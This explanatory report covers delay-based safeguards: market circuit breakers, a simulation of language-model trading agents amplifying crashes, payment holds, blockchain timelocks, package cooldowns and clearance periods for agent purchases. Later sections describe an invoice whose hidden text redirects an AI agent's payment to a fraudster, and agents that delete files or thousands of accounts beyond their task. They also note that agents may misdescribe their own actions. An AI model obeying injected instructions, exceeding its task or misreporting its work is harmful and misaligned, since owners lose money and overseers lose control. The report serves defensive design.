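The timing suggests that the pause helped. The fund's program still had 40,000 contracts to sell at 2:45:28, so an end to its selling can't explain the recovery. Five seconds is long enough for other programs to detect a low price and send orders, and the auction executed these together instead of letting each sale push the price down further. But the contract might have recovered anyway, since low prices attract buyers, and many of the smaller price jumps that Braun and colleagues studied reversed without any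 pause. Like the interval between Taiwan's auctions, five seconds was too short for people to step in.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They also cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who think the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down. If so, the size of the sale only partly explains the crash.

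Regulators acted before they had an answer. In his *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, the CFTC's Bart Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" to briefly halt trading when prices moved too violently. In June 2010, American exchanges began to pause trading in any stock whose price had moved 10% within five minutes.

### The parts of a circuit breaker

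Whoever designs a breaker has to decide what triggers it, what it stops, how long it lasts and how trading restarts.

| Breaker | Trigger | Scope | Length | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME safeguard, 2010 | Stop-loss orders would move the price more than six index points | One futures contract | 5 seconds | Auction |
| Price bands for large American shares | The price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% from its average over the last five minutes | One share | 5 minutes | Auction |
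| American market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All shares and share options | 15 minutes at 7% and 13%, the rest of the day at 20% | Auction, or the next day's normal opening |

The price bands, called Limit Up-Limit Down, replaced the 2010 rule for individual shares. No trade can happen outside the bands, even before a pause begins. The 15-second wait keeps a momentary shortage of offers from stopping the market.

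Of the two American triggers, only the market-wide halt responds to a slow fall, because it measures the index's total drop from the previous day's close. The price band compares a share's price with its own recent average, which moves with the price, so it responds only to a fast change. A share can lose 30% between morning and afternoon without triggering a pause if it falls slowly enough.

A circuit breaker that covers too few markets can let the trouble continue in others, as happened in 2010. American futures now stop trading when shares do. According to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a 20% fall in the S&P 500 ends the day's trading in both. A longer pause gives people more time to think but also makes those who urgently need to sell wait longer. The 7% and 13% halts can each occur only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m., when a 15-minute halt would take up nearly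 half the remaining time.

Reopening is harder than stopping, because nobody knows the right price after a halt. An auction helps by collecting everyone's orders before setting a price. Since October 2020, CME has also reopened its share-index futures ten minutes into a market-wide halt, five minutes before the shares, so that share traders can see the futures price.

Price triggers also go off in response to real news. On 9 April 2025, CME's current short pause, Velocity Logic, stopped trading in share-index futures several times after the United States announced that it was pausing tariffs, according to documentation from Databento, a market-data company.

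### From Black Monday to China's four days

American exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of large companies fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The halts then triggered only once in more than 30 years, on 27 October 1997, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*.

The narrower limits on individual products have been used more often. Before the stock market opened on 24 August 2015, S&P 500 futures hit their price limits several times, while private investors' stop-loss orders executed about 40 index points below the prices they expected, according to the trading forum NexusFi. A forum is a weak source for the exact figure, but the problem is familiar. A price limit can prevent trades at extreme prices without bringing in buyers at better ones.

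China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted only four trading days. The rule took effect on 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year. A 5% fall would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. Prices fell from the opening that day and reached the first threshold at about 13:13, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). They reached the second soon after trading resumed. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines both days. The regulator suspended the rule after the second closure.

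Critics in China thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who needed to sell that day had a good reason to do so in the first few minutes after trading resumed. In the United States, the market would have to fall another six points to reach the next threshold, which would stop trading for only 15 minutes.

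The breaker did not cause the whole fall, because prices had already dropped 5% before it first stopped trading. But without the breaker, it is hard to explain why prices fell the last two percentage points so quickly on both days.

### Four halts in March 2020

The American breaker had its first serious test when COVID-19 spread. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes what happened on each of the four days when the S&P 500 fell 7%.

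| Date | Halt began | After reopening | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Recovered to 5.5% down, then fell | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | Started lower, recovered, then fell in the last 35 minutes | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Fell further, then recovered | −5.2% |

The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members represented the exchanges, which run the breaker, and its advisers came from large investment and trading firms, so they had some interest in finding that the system worked. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, reached a similar conclusion from detailed trading data. On average, share prices stabilized after the halts, selling pressure eased, and prices became more informative. But Investment Executive reported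 that the federation also found wider spreads, which made trading more expensive.

On three of the four days, the market closed lower than the level that had triggered the halt. That doesn't show that the halts failed, because the bad news was real and prices needed to fall. A comparison with China is more useful. The US index, unlike China's, never went on to reach its next threshold, which was 13%, even on the day it lost 12%. Still, nobody knows how the market would have behaved without the halts.

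The third halt was unusual because it began one second after the market opened. Most of the shares in the index had not yet completed their opening auctions, so the halt mostly postponed trading instead of interrupting it. The group considered preventing halts so soon after the opening but recommended no change. It also rejected lowering the first threshold to 5%, because the industry had already had bad experiences with thresholds that were too low.

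But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, questioned in an MIT Sloan article whether the market had needed so many pauses when the economy was suffering a major real shock. By then, he had spent years working on a theory of how circuit breakers can worsen a market decline.

### The magnet effect

Economists call the rush to sell before an expected halt the magnet effect.

Suppose the index is down 6%, a circuit breaker will stop trading at 7%, and an investor has to raise cash today. The investor expects to get 3% less for the shares if a halt comes first. Waiting therefore costs 0.3% on average if the chance of a halt is 10%, and 1.5% if it is 50%. A halt becomes more likely as the index nears 7%, so the investor has more reason to sell at once, and each sale pushes the index closer to the threshold.

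In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) used a mathematical model to compare a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, sharp falls become more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading surges. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that the breaker lowers share prices in general and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. The later paper reports market data that support these predictions. In the model, breakers can leave investors either better or worse off overall, so the paper doesn't conclude that exchanges should abolish them.

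Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because a price that is already falling fast is more likely to reach a threshold. Rapid falls just before halts therefore don't prove that the halts attracted them. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) partly avoids this problem by examining Chinese shares near the highest price the rules allowed that day. By one measure, the pull of this ceiling was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering the market-wide breaker. These shares were rising while the market fell, so the general panic can't easily explain the result. But the result comes from a small group of shares in an exceptional week.

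*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) used a far larger sample of 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges. It tested whether traders became more aggressive, traded more or moved prices more sharply just before an interruption, and found little sign of a magnet effect.

Both results could be right. A trader caught in a European interruption can trade again within minutes, so traders have little reason to sell early, whereas China's second halt lasted until the next day. If the length of the halt explains the difference, short pauses are safer than long ones, and a long halt needs a threshold that the market will rarely come near. Some theoretical work suggests that the pull is weaker when the trigger is volatility instead of a price level.

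### 400 AI traders and a false headline

Traders who use AI agents may be more likely to sell at the same moment, because many of the agents run on the same few models. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, tested how this could affect a market and which kinds of pause would help.

They first measured how three language models trade. They showed GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same 108 situations three times each. In every situation, the model held 300 shares in a company and could buy, sell or do nothing. The situations combined nine recent price changes, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, with three companies and two starting positions (just bought or already down 3%). In half of them, the model also saw an unsourced headline reporting that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

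DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the headline appeared, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. Without the headline, Luna never traded, while DeepSeek usually sold after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents that followed these measured patterns into a simulated market for a single stock worth $100 a share. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as a popular trading agent took to reach one. Other traders knew the stock's true value and bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below it.

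This number is why the speed of selling matters so much. Selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes means selling 200 a second, which the other traders absorb when the price is $2.50 too low. In the simulation, such a sale lowered the price by 2.6%. But 400 agents who together own the same number of shares nearly all sell within four minutes of the false headline. They sell about 500 shares a second, enough to hold the price roughly $6 too low. The actual fall was larger, about 9.6%, because the agents sold in blocks of 300 and each sale moved the price more as the market became volatile.

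Wang and Saxena define a crash as a fall of at least 5%. The market crashed in every run with 300 or more agents, but in only 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents. The agents also worsened falls unrelated to the headline. A crash modelled on the one in 2010 lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna's agents did not deepen it because they did not react to price changes.

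The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents and different safeguards.

| Safeguard | False headline | Moderate sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| American price bands | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Fast freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast freeze and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
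| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

### Why the price bands missed it

The American price bands did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs that combined the false headline with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, and the average that determines the band fell along with the price.

Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes. Its average over the last five minutes is then $96.80, and the lower limit is 5% below that, at $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching the limit. If it had dropped to $92 in a few seconds, the average would still have been almost $100, and the limit would have stopped the fall at about $95. The band therefore misses a drop that takes as long as an agent's decision cycle, even though it catches a sudden one. This matters to the Bank of England, which is studying market-wide breakers for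 faulty AI, because a trigger that works for fast trading programs may not work for slower language models.

The fast freeze uses a more sensitive trigger. If the price falls within one minute by more than three standard deviations (three times its typical variation in a calm market), software blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes without first querying the language model. After the headline, this stopped most of the sales before they went through.

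The loss limits also operate outside the model. They prevent an agent from holding more than 300 shares, and from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The limits worked well against falling prices but less well against the headline, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. The market still crashed in 6% of the runs with the headline.

### Stop trading instead of selling

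When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order, which sells the shares at the same 3% loss, the share lost more than half its value in 400 of 450 simulated runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to trigger other agents' stop-loss orders, which lowered it further. The freeze did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and stop-loss orders in place, the 2010-sized crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

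A stop-loss order may still make sense for a single investor, because one small sale hardly moves the price. Giving the same order to hundreds of agents that hold the same share is dangerous. An agent that only stops trading keeps its own losses but doesn't cause losses for the others.

The 2010-sized crash also deepened, from 17.3% to 35.9%, when DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, because they kept selling before the other traders could absorb the earlier sales. With the freeze and the loss limits, the fall was 9.2% at either speed. So a company that wants its agents to react quickly in a crisis should speed up the software that stops them, because speeding up the model helps little.

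Few published designs include such software. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading agents and found none with a halt that works without waiting for the language model. None of the seven projects that had released their code enforced a loss limit outside the model. These agents are research prototypes, though, and commercial products may be better protected.

### The cost of false alarms

A sensitive trigger also stops agents when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because they often bought after small price falls, which moved the price more. At ten minutes each, these false alarms could block the Gemini agents for an average of 24 minutes per calm hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced the false alarms to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and still kept price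 falls within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents.

Together with the freeze, the 300-share cap cut the Gemini agents' trading by more than half, because they already held 300 shares and could not buy more. A 600-share cap restored their trading and weakened the protection only slightly.

A freeze could also trap investors when the bad news is true, so Wang and Saxena tested this case by lowering the share's real value by 8%. Without safeguards, the agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. But this result depends on other traders knowing the new value at once and continuing to buy, whereas in 2010 most of the offers to buy disappeared.

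### How far to trust the simulation

The simulated share was thinly traded, so 400 agents could move its price a long way. In a market five times as deep, causing the same crash took about 1,500 agents. That is only about 1% of the accounts that the American broker Robinhood had opened for AI agents by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to trade the same share using one model's decisions.

Real agents would probably spread out their orders more. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents crashed it in 97%. Varying the cycles therefore raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash but did not remove the danger.

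The measured patterns come from only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and position. The small sample matters little for the headline, where the models were consistent, but more for the price falls. When Wang and Saxena resampled Gemini's answers, the share of runs in which 800 of its agents turned the moderate sale into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. They also let Luna make live decisions after the headline, with prices its own agents had already moved, and the market crashed about as often as before.

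The test favored the freeze in two ways. Every agent had it, whereas a real company can install it only on its own agents. The agents also did not know about it and reacted to prices, headlines and their own losses, so the simulation could not produce a magnet effect.

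## Hold a consequential action before it takes effect

A circuit breaker limits harm that builds up over many actions. When a single action does all the damage, as at PocketOS, the delay has to come before that action takes effect.

### How a holding period works

A person or program submits an action. The system records exactly what the action will do and notifies the people who may object. Any of them can cancel it during a set waiting period. If nobody does, the action takes effect as recorded when the period ends.

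The record of a held action has to be final. If a payment's recipient can change during the wait, the payment that people check may not be the one that goes through. The system also needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds. Singapore's banks release a held payment if the customer does nothing, while a check that India has proposed would cancel the payment unless a second person approves it. Releasing by default is more convenient when most held actions are legitimate, but cancelling is safer when nobody may be paying attention.

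A company can hold every action of a certain type or only suspicious ones. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent. Holding all of them for a day would delay 999,900 legitimate payments. If software flags 80% of the frauds and 0.1% of the legitimate payments, and the bank holds only flagged payments, it delays about 1,000 legitimate payments, but 20 frauds go through without a hold.

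Holding every instance of an action makes more sense when the action is rare. Most people add a new payee only occasionally, so a wait is a small inconvenience, and it works even when the bank's software flags nothing. The Singaporean bank DBS makes customers wait 12 hours before a new payee or a higher transfer limit takes effect, and alerts them in the meantime, according to Fintech News Singapore. The delay prevents a thief who gets into an account from immediately raising the limit and emptying it.

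### Britain's extra 72 hours

Until 30 October 2024, British banks had to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day. They can now hold some payments for up to 72 hours longer. To do so, a bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*.

The rule is mainly for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. Passwords and fingerprint checks don't help because the real customer is making the payment. The customer can cancel it but doesn't want to, so the bank needs time to investigate and change the customer's mind. The UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* describes this as breaking the fraudsters' spell.

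The bank has to tell the customer about the delay and how to unblock the payment. It also has to cover any interest or late fees the delay causes, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024). This gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly. Ben Donaldson of UK Finance, the banks' trade group, expected them to use the power "fairly sparingly". The Global Treasurer's *New Four-Day Freeze on Suspicious Payments Sparks Mortgage Concerns* (2024) reported unease in the property market, where a late payment can hold up a purchase. When the Financial Conduct Authority consulted on its guidance, the main feedback was about when to delay a payment and what a bank has to do afterwards.

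It is hard to tell how much fraud the extra time has stopped. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) covers how many scam payments the 14 largest banking groups send and receive and how much they reimburse, but not how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate. In October 2024, Britain also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. That gave banks a strong reason to prevent it by any means they had, so nobody can credit a later fall in losses to the holds alone.

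### Singapore's hold on emptying accounts

Singapore's rule has a more mechanical trigger, described in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025). Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks have watched for accounts with at least S$50,000 that lose more than half their balance within 24 hours.

Suppose a customer with S$100,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send S$25,000 in the afternoon. The second transfer would bring the total to 55% of the balance, so the bank either rejects it or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with every later transfer. The first S$30,000 has already gone, so the rule may not protect the first half of a customer's savings, though it is good at protecting the rest.

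The customer can cancel a held transfer through the bank's app, website or call centre. A customer who urgently needs the transfer to go through can verify it with the bank. The rule doesn't apply to standing instructions, bills paid to recognized organizations or cash withdrawals.

The rule also inconveniences honest customers. Banks may hold a transfer between a customer's own accounts at different banks because they can't confirm who owns an account at another bank, Fintech News Singapore reported after complaints in The Straits Times. OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework* says customers cannot opt out. The banks' association advised people to plan share purchases and other urgent transactions in advance.

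Losses have fallen since the rule began. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) puts them at S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, down 17.9% from a year earlier. Cases with losses of at least S$100,000, the kind the hold should prevent, fell by 24.5%.

But the hold can't explain all of this. About S$49 million of the S$90 million fall was in losses from victims' cryptocurrency accounts and wallets, which a hold on bank transfers doesn't cover. Other losses fell by only about 10%. The police also blocked tens of thousands of phone lines and websites, and investigated more than 2,900 suspected scammers and money mules (people whose accounts scammers use to move money). In a separate two-month operation, police and five banks disrupted over 600 scam attempts and averted more than S$38 million in losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam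 Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026).

The banks' association says security measures averted S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025. The 24-hour rule did not exist yet, so this figure is evidence only for the banks' earlier measures.

The hold probably prevented some losses. In about 81% of reported scams the victims made the transfers themselves, and some must have realized within a day that something was wrong. But these figures don't show how many did, or how many legitimate payments the banks delayed.

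### India drops the compulsory hour

The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (April 2026) proposed a much broader rule, a one-hour hold on transfers of ₹10,000 (about $100) or more. The payer could cancel for any reason. Payments to merchants, recurring payments and cheques would be exempt.

The central bank chose the ₹10,000 threshold well. Payments above it make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost, so smaller payments could stay instant with almost no loss of protection. Reported losses rose from ₹5.5 billion in 2021 to ₹229 billion in 2025, which is enough to justify some inconvenience.

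Customers would have been able to exempt a particular payment or payee from the wait. The central bank recognized that fraudsters could talk victims into using this exemption. An hour may also be too short for some scams. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police officers and keep the victim under watch by video call, sometimes for days. A victim who is still on the call when the hour ends is no more likely to cancel than before.

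In November the central bank dropped the compulsory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Under its new draft, customers could choose a trusted person who must approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. If that person doesn't approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer. This involves someone the fraudster hasn't been manipulating, which seems more promising than giving the victim another hour. But the scheme is voluntary and does not cover UPI, India's popular instant payment system.

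The draft would also give customers a "stop switch" that blocks all future payments they initiate. It would take effect at once, but turning it off would require authentication at least as strong as turning it on, according to MK's *RBI draft*. Most of the rules would start in July 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

Other places have not set a fixed national waiting period. Swedish banks agreed in 2024 to add cooling-off periods but left the design to each bank. Australian banks promised more warnings and payment delays in their 2023 Scam-Safe Accord, and a 2025 law requires them to take reasonable steps against scams without prescribing how long a delay should last. Since October 2025, the European Union has instead required banks in the euro area to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, and to check beforehand whether the recipient's name matches the account.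 The name check catches a fraudster who uses a false name, but not one who persuades the victim to pay a real person's account.

### Timelocks on blockchains

Blockchain projects use holding periods to protect users from the people who control the software. A blockchain lending service may hold billions of dollars in programs that run automatically, and anyone who can change those programs may be able to take the money. In many projects, token holders vote on changes.

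A timelock is a program that publishes an approved change, waits for a fixed time such as two days, and only then lets anyone carry it out. Users who dislike the change can withdraw their money before it takes effect. In some projects, a named group can also cancel the change.

The theft from Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay at one dollar, shows why the wait has to come after the decision. Beanstalk let a two-thirds majority approve an emergency proposal and carry it out immediately if it had been submitted at least a day earlier. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's assets. A day later, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion with flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction. In that transaction, the attacker used the money to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the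 assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

Beanstalk had a one-day delay, but it ended before the deciding vote. During that day, the proposal had little support, so it looked harmless to anyone who counted the votes. Even a one-minute wait after the vote would have prevented this version of the attack, because the attacker had to repay the loans with the stolen assets in the same transaction.

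A delay between a vote and the transfer it approved helped the lending service Compound in July 2024. A group led by a trader known as Humpy won a vote to move 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into a product the group had created. The vote was close, at about 682,000 to 634,000, and opponents called the proposal an attack on the project. Compound's timelock held the transfer for two days after the vote, which gave the two sides time to negotiate before the tokens moved. Humpy cancelled the proposal in return for a plan to pay token holders part of the service's income.

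In September 2021, a delay had already held up an urgent fix at the same service. An update with a bug began giving users far too many tokens, putting about $80 million worth at risk. Compound's developers quickly understood the problem but couldn't immediately stop the payments, because every change had to go through a process that took about a week. Before a fix took effect, at least another $60 million worth of tokens flowed into the faulty program.

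The two cases suggest that changes giving somebody more power over other people's money should take effect only after a delay, while a named group should be able to pause the system at once. DBS's rule for higher transfer limits and India's stop switch follow the same logic. Someone could abuse the power to pause, but a wrongful pause is usually easier to undo than a theft.

### Waiting before installing new software

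Modern programs include hundreds of packages, pieces of code that other people wrote and published. Many companies install new versions automatically. If an attacker takes over a package author's account and publishes a malicious version, it can reach thousands of companies before anyone looks at it.

In September 2025, an attacker tricked the maintainer of several popular JavaScript packages into giving up his login details, then published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions were available for only about two hours, but the security company Wiz found the code in roughly one in ten of the cloud environments it examined.

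A package cooldown is a rule that a company installs a new version of a software package only after it has been public for some time, such as a week. The company does not have to check anything during the wait. It relies on somebody else to find any problem and remove the release. In 2025 the update tool Dependabot and the package manager pnpm added a setting for this.

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 essay, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. He looked at ten prominent attacks and found that in eight of them, someone discovered the malicious version in less than a week, and in several cases within hours. A one-week cooldown would have protected companies from those eight attacks, and a two-week cooldown from all but one of the ten.

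These are well-known attacks on popular packages, which many people examine. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studied 174 malicious packages, which stayed available for an average of 209 days. Most of them imitated the names of popular packages and relied on typing mistakes, so few people had reason to look at them. Detection has also become faster since then. A cooldown therefore protects well against a hijacked popular package but poorly against an obscure malicious one. Neither collection can include attacks that nobody has found.

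Waiting to install new software versions also delays security fixes. On 3 December 2025 the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released a fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Within hours, Amazon saw hackers trying to exploit the flaw. A company that waited a week to install the fix would have been in far more danger from the known flaw than from the small chance that the new version was malicious.

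The remedy is to exempt security fixes, as Dependabot's cooldown does. Dependabot identifies these fixes from a database of published flaws, so an attacker can't skip the wait just by calling a release a security fix. Some real fixes will still arrive late, because developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

A second objection is that a cooldown works only because other people don't use one. Suppose 10,000 companies install a malicious version on the first day, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of noticing. The chance that at least one notices is about 86%. If all but 100 of them wait a week, the chance that anyone notices during that week falls to 2%, and the other 9,900 then install the version together.

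Woodruff answers that security companies find most attacks by automatically scanning new releases, which they can do before anyone installs them. This is a good answer for most attacks, but a weaker one for the one attack that a two-week cooldown would have missed, a hidden back door in a compression tool called xz. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024, five weeks after its release, because logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should have. He was running an early version of a Linux system. The stable versions that most companies use had not yet adopted the release. Slow adoption protected those companies, but it took an early user to find the back door.

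A sensible compromise is for some people to install new versions early on machines that hold nothing valuable. Package registries could also delay every release for a few hours while scanners examine it, which would protect everyone equally without making anyone the test case.

### Clearance periods for agents' purchases

AI agents already make purchases and other commitments for companies, and two companies' agents can agree on a deal without anyone at either company seeing it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) proposes several holding periods for such cases. Staff at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, wrote it for the Australian government.

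Their main proposal is a clearance period, a cooling-off time between a deal and its completion. In their example, a company tells its purchasing agent that it can spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, the company realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. A clearance period would let the company cancel the deal instead of having to rely on the marketplace's dispute process.

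A fast check would work better here. If the agent had been required to reconfirm its limit just before buying, software would have blocked the purchase immediately. Reid and colleagues recommend this check too. The clearance period is more useful for mistakes that no rule describes, such as buying servers that don't fit the company's racks. Reid and colleagues also suggest that both agents state the terms in a standard format before committing, so that people have clear terms to review.

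A clearance period only works if the seller has to wait too. Once the seller has shipped the goods or hired its own subcontractors, cancelling moves the harm to somebody else instead of undoing it. But the delays add up when purchases depend on one another. If every purchase has a one-day clearance period, one that depends on three others could take four days to become final.

Buyers can also abuse free cancellation. A buyer's agent could reserve the same servers from ten sellers, wait to see whose price falls, and cancel the other nine orders. The sellers would be holding stock for customers who never intended to buy it, and would raise prices to cover the cost. A small cancellation fee would discourage this and still cost much less than an unwanted $20,000 purchase.

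Reid and colleagues propose compulsory transaction delays for a different problem, in which many agents react to the same signal. Suppose an insurer cuts its price slightly and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price in response, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, and the cycle starts again. A delay between an agent's decision and the switch would slow the cycle and give companies and regulators time to respond.

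A delay can also make such cycles worse if the insurer learns of the switches only when they take effect a day later. Its low price then stays in place all day and attracts even more agents, so it has to raise the price further. The insurer should therefore see pending switches immediately, even though they take effect later.

### Who pays when somebody fools the agent?

A holding period will miss some bad payments, and the law is unclear about who should bear the loss. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026, gives the example of a very small British business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

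There are two ways to recover such money in Britain, but neither clearly applies. Banks must refund payments the customer didn't authorize. But the business knowingly gave its agent the power to pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the business consented in advance. The business could reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not someone who hid instructions in an invoice.

The other way is compulsory reimbursement for authorised push payment fraud, which covers very small businesses as well as consumers. It applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer" into paying. Here the fraudster deceived only software, and the rules don't settle whether that counts.

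American shoppers face similar uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give them different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. The bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper told the agent to buy. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel thought AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a strong reason to make agents safer, but it wouldn't settle the British invoice case, where the instructions were so broad that it is hard to say whether the agent exceeded them.

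India's draft rules would count a bank as negligent if it failed to apply the limits a customer had chosen or to respond promptly to a complaint, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). The same principle could be extended to clearance periods, so that a bank would bear the loss if it ignored a cancellation, and a seller would bear it if it shipped the goods too early.

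The hard case is an owner who received a notice and did nothing. If silence counts as consent, a clearance period could leave the owner worse off than no clearance period at all. A bank could send 300 notices a day, knowing that nobody will read them all, and then refuse a refund because the owner had a chance to object. A fairer rule would count silence as consent only when the notice clearly stated what was unusual about the payment, such as a supplier's new bank details, and the owner had a realistic chance to read it.

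## Make sure someone uses the time

A holding period is wasted unless somebody looks at the action in time, understands what it would do and can stop it.

### What the reviewer has to see

Many approval requests show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent go ahead without asking. In 31, the request gave them too little information to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code hidden in that file. Someone who looked at that line for a whole day still couldn't tell what the code does.

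Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they handle agents' requests. They recommend that a request show an action's consequences and whether it is reversible, and that it separate what the agent is allowed to do from what the user meant it to do. Suppose a company asks an agent to remove test accounts, and the agent tries to delete 14,200 accounts. The most useful fact for the reviewer is that 13,900 of them placed an order this year. With that fact, the reviewer can see that the action doesn't fit the task without reading any code.

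Software outside the agent should write this notice, because the agent may describe its own action wrongly. In the survey, 62.6% of respondents had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated check that doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't mislead the check.

### Who may cancel

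More people should be able to cancel a held action than to approve it, as with pausing a blockchain project, because a mistaken cancellation is usually easier to undo than a mistaken approval. For a held deletion, the people able to cancel could include the on-call engineer and the team whose data would be deleted. The employee who requested the deletion shouldn't be the only reviewer, since that person wants it to go through.

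The authority to stop a system is useless without a working control. The director at Meta whose agent kept deleting her e-mails had the right to stop it but couldn't do so from her phone. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that people need controls that let them quickly start, end and reverse an intervention. Herrmann also wants interventions to end automatically after a set time or event, so that the system resumes even if someone forgets to turn it back on.

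A stop button also needs a rule for work in progress. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They point out that an interrupted agent could abort at once or finish its current step, and may need a safe way to undo recent steps. An agent should abort a deletion at once, but if it is halfway through moving money between two accounts, it should probably finish the transfer or reverse it.

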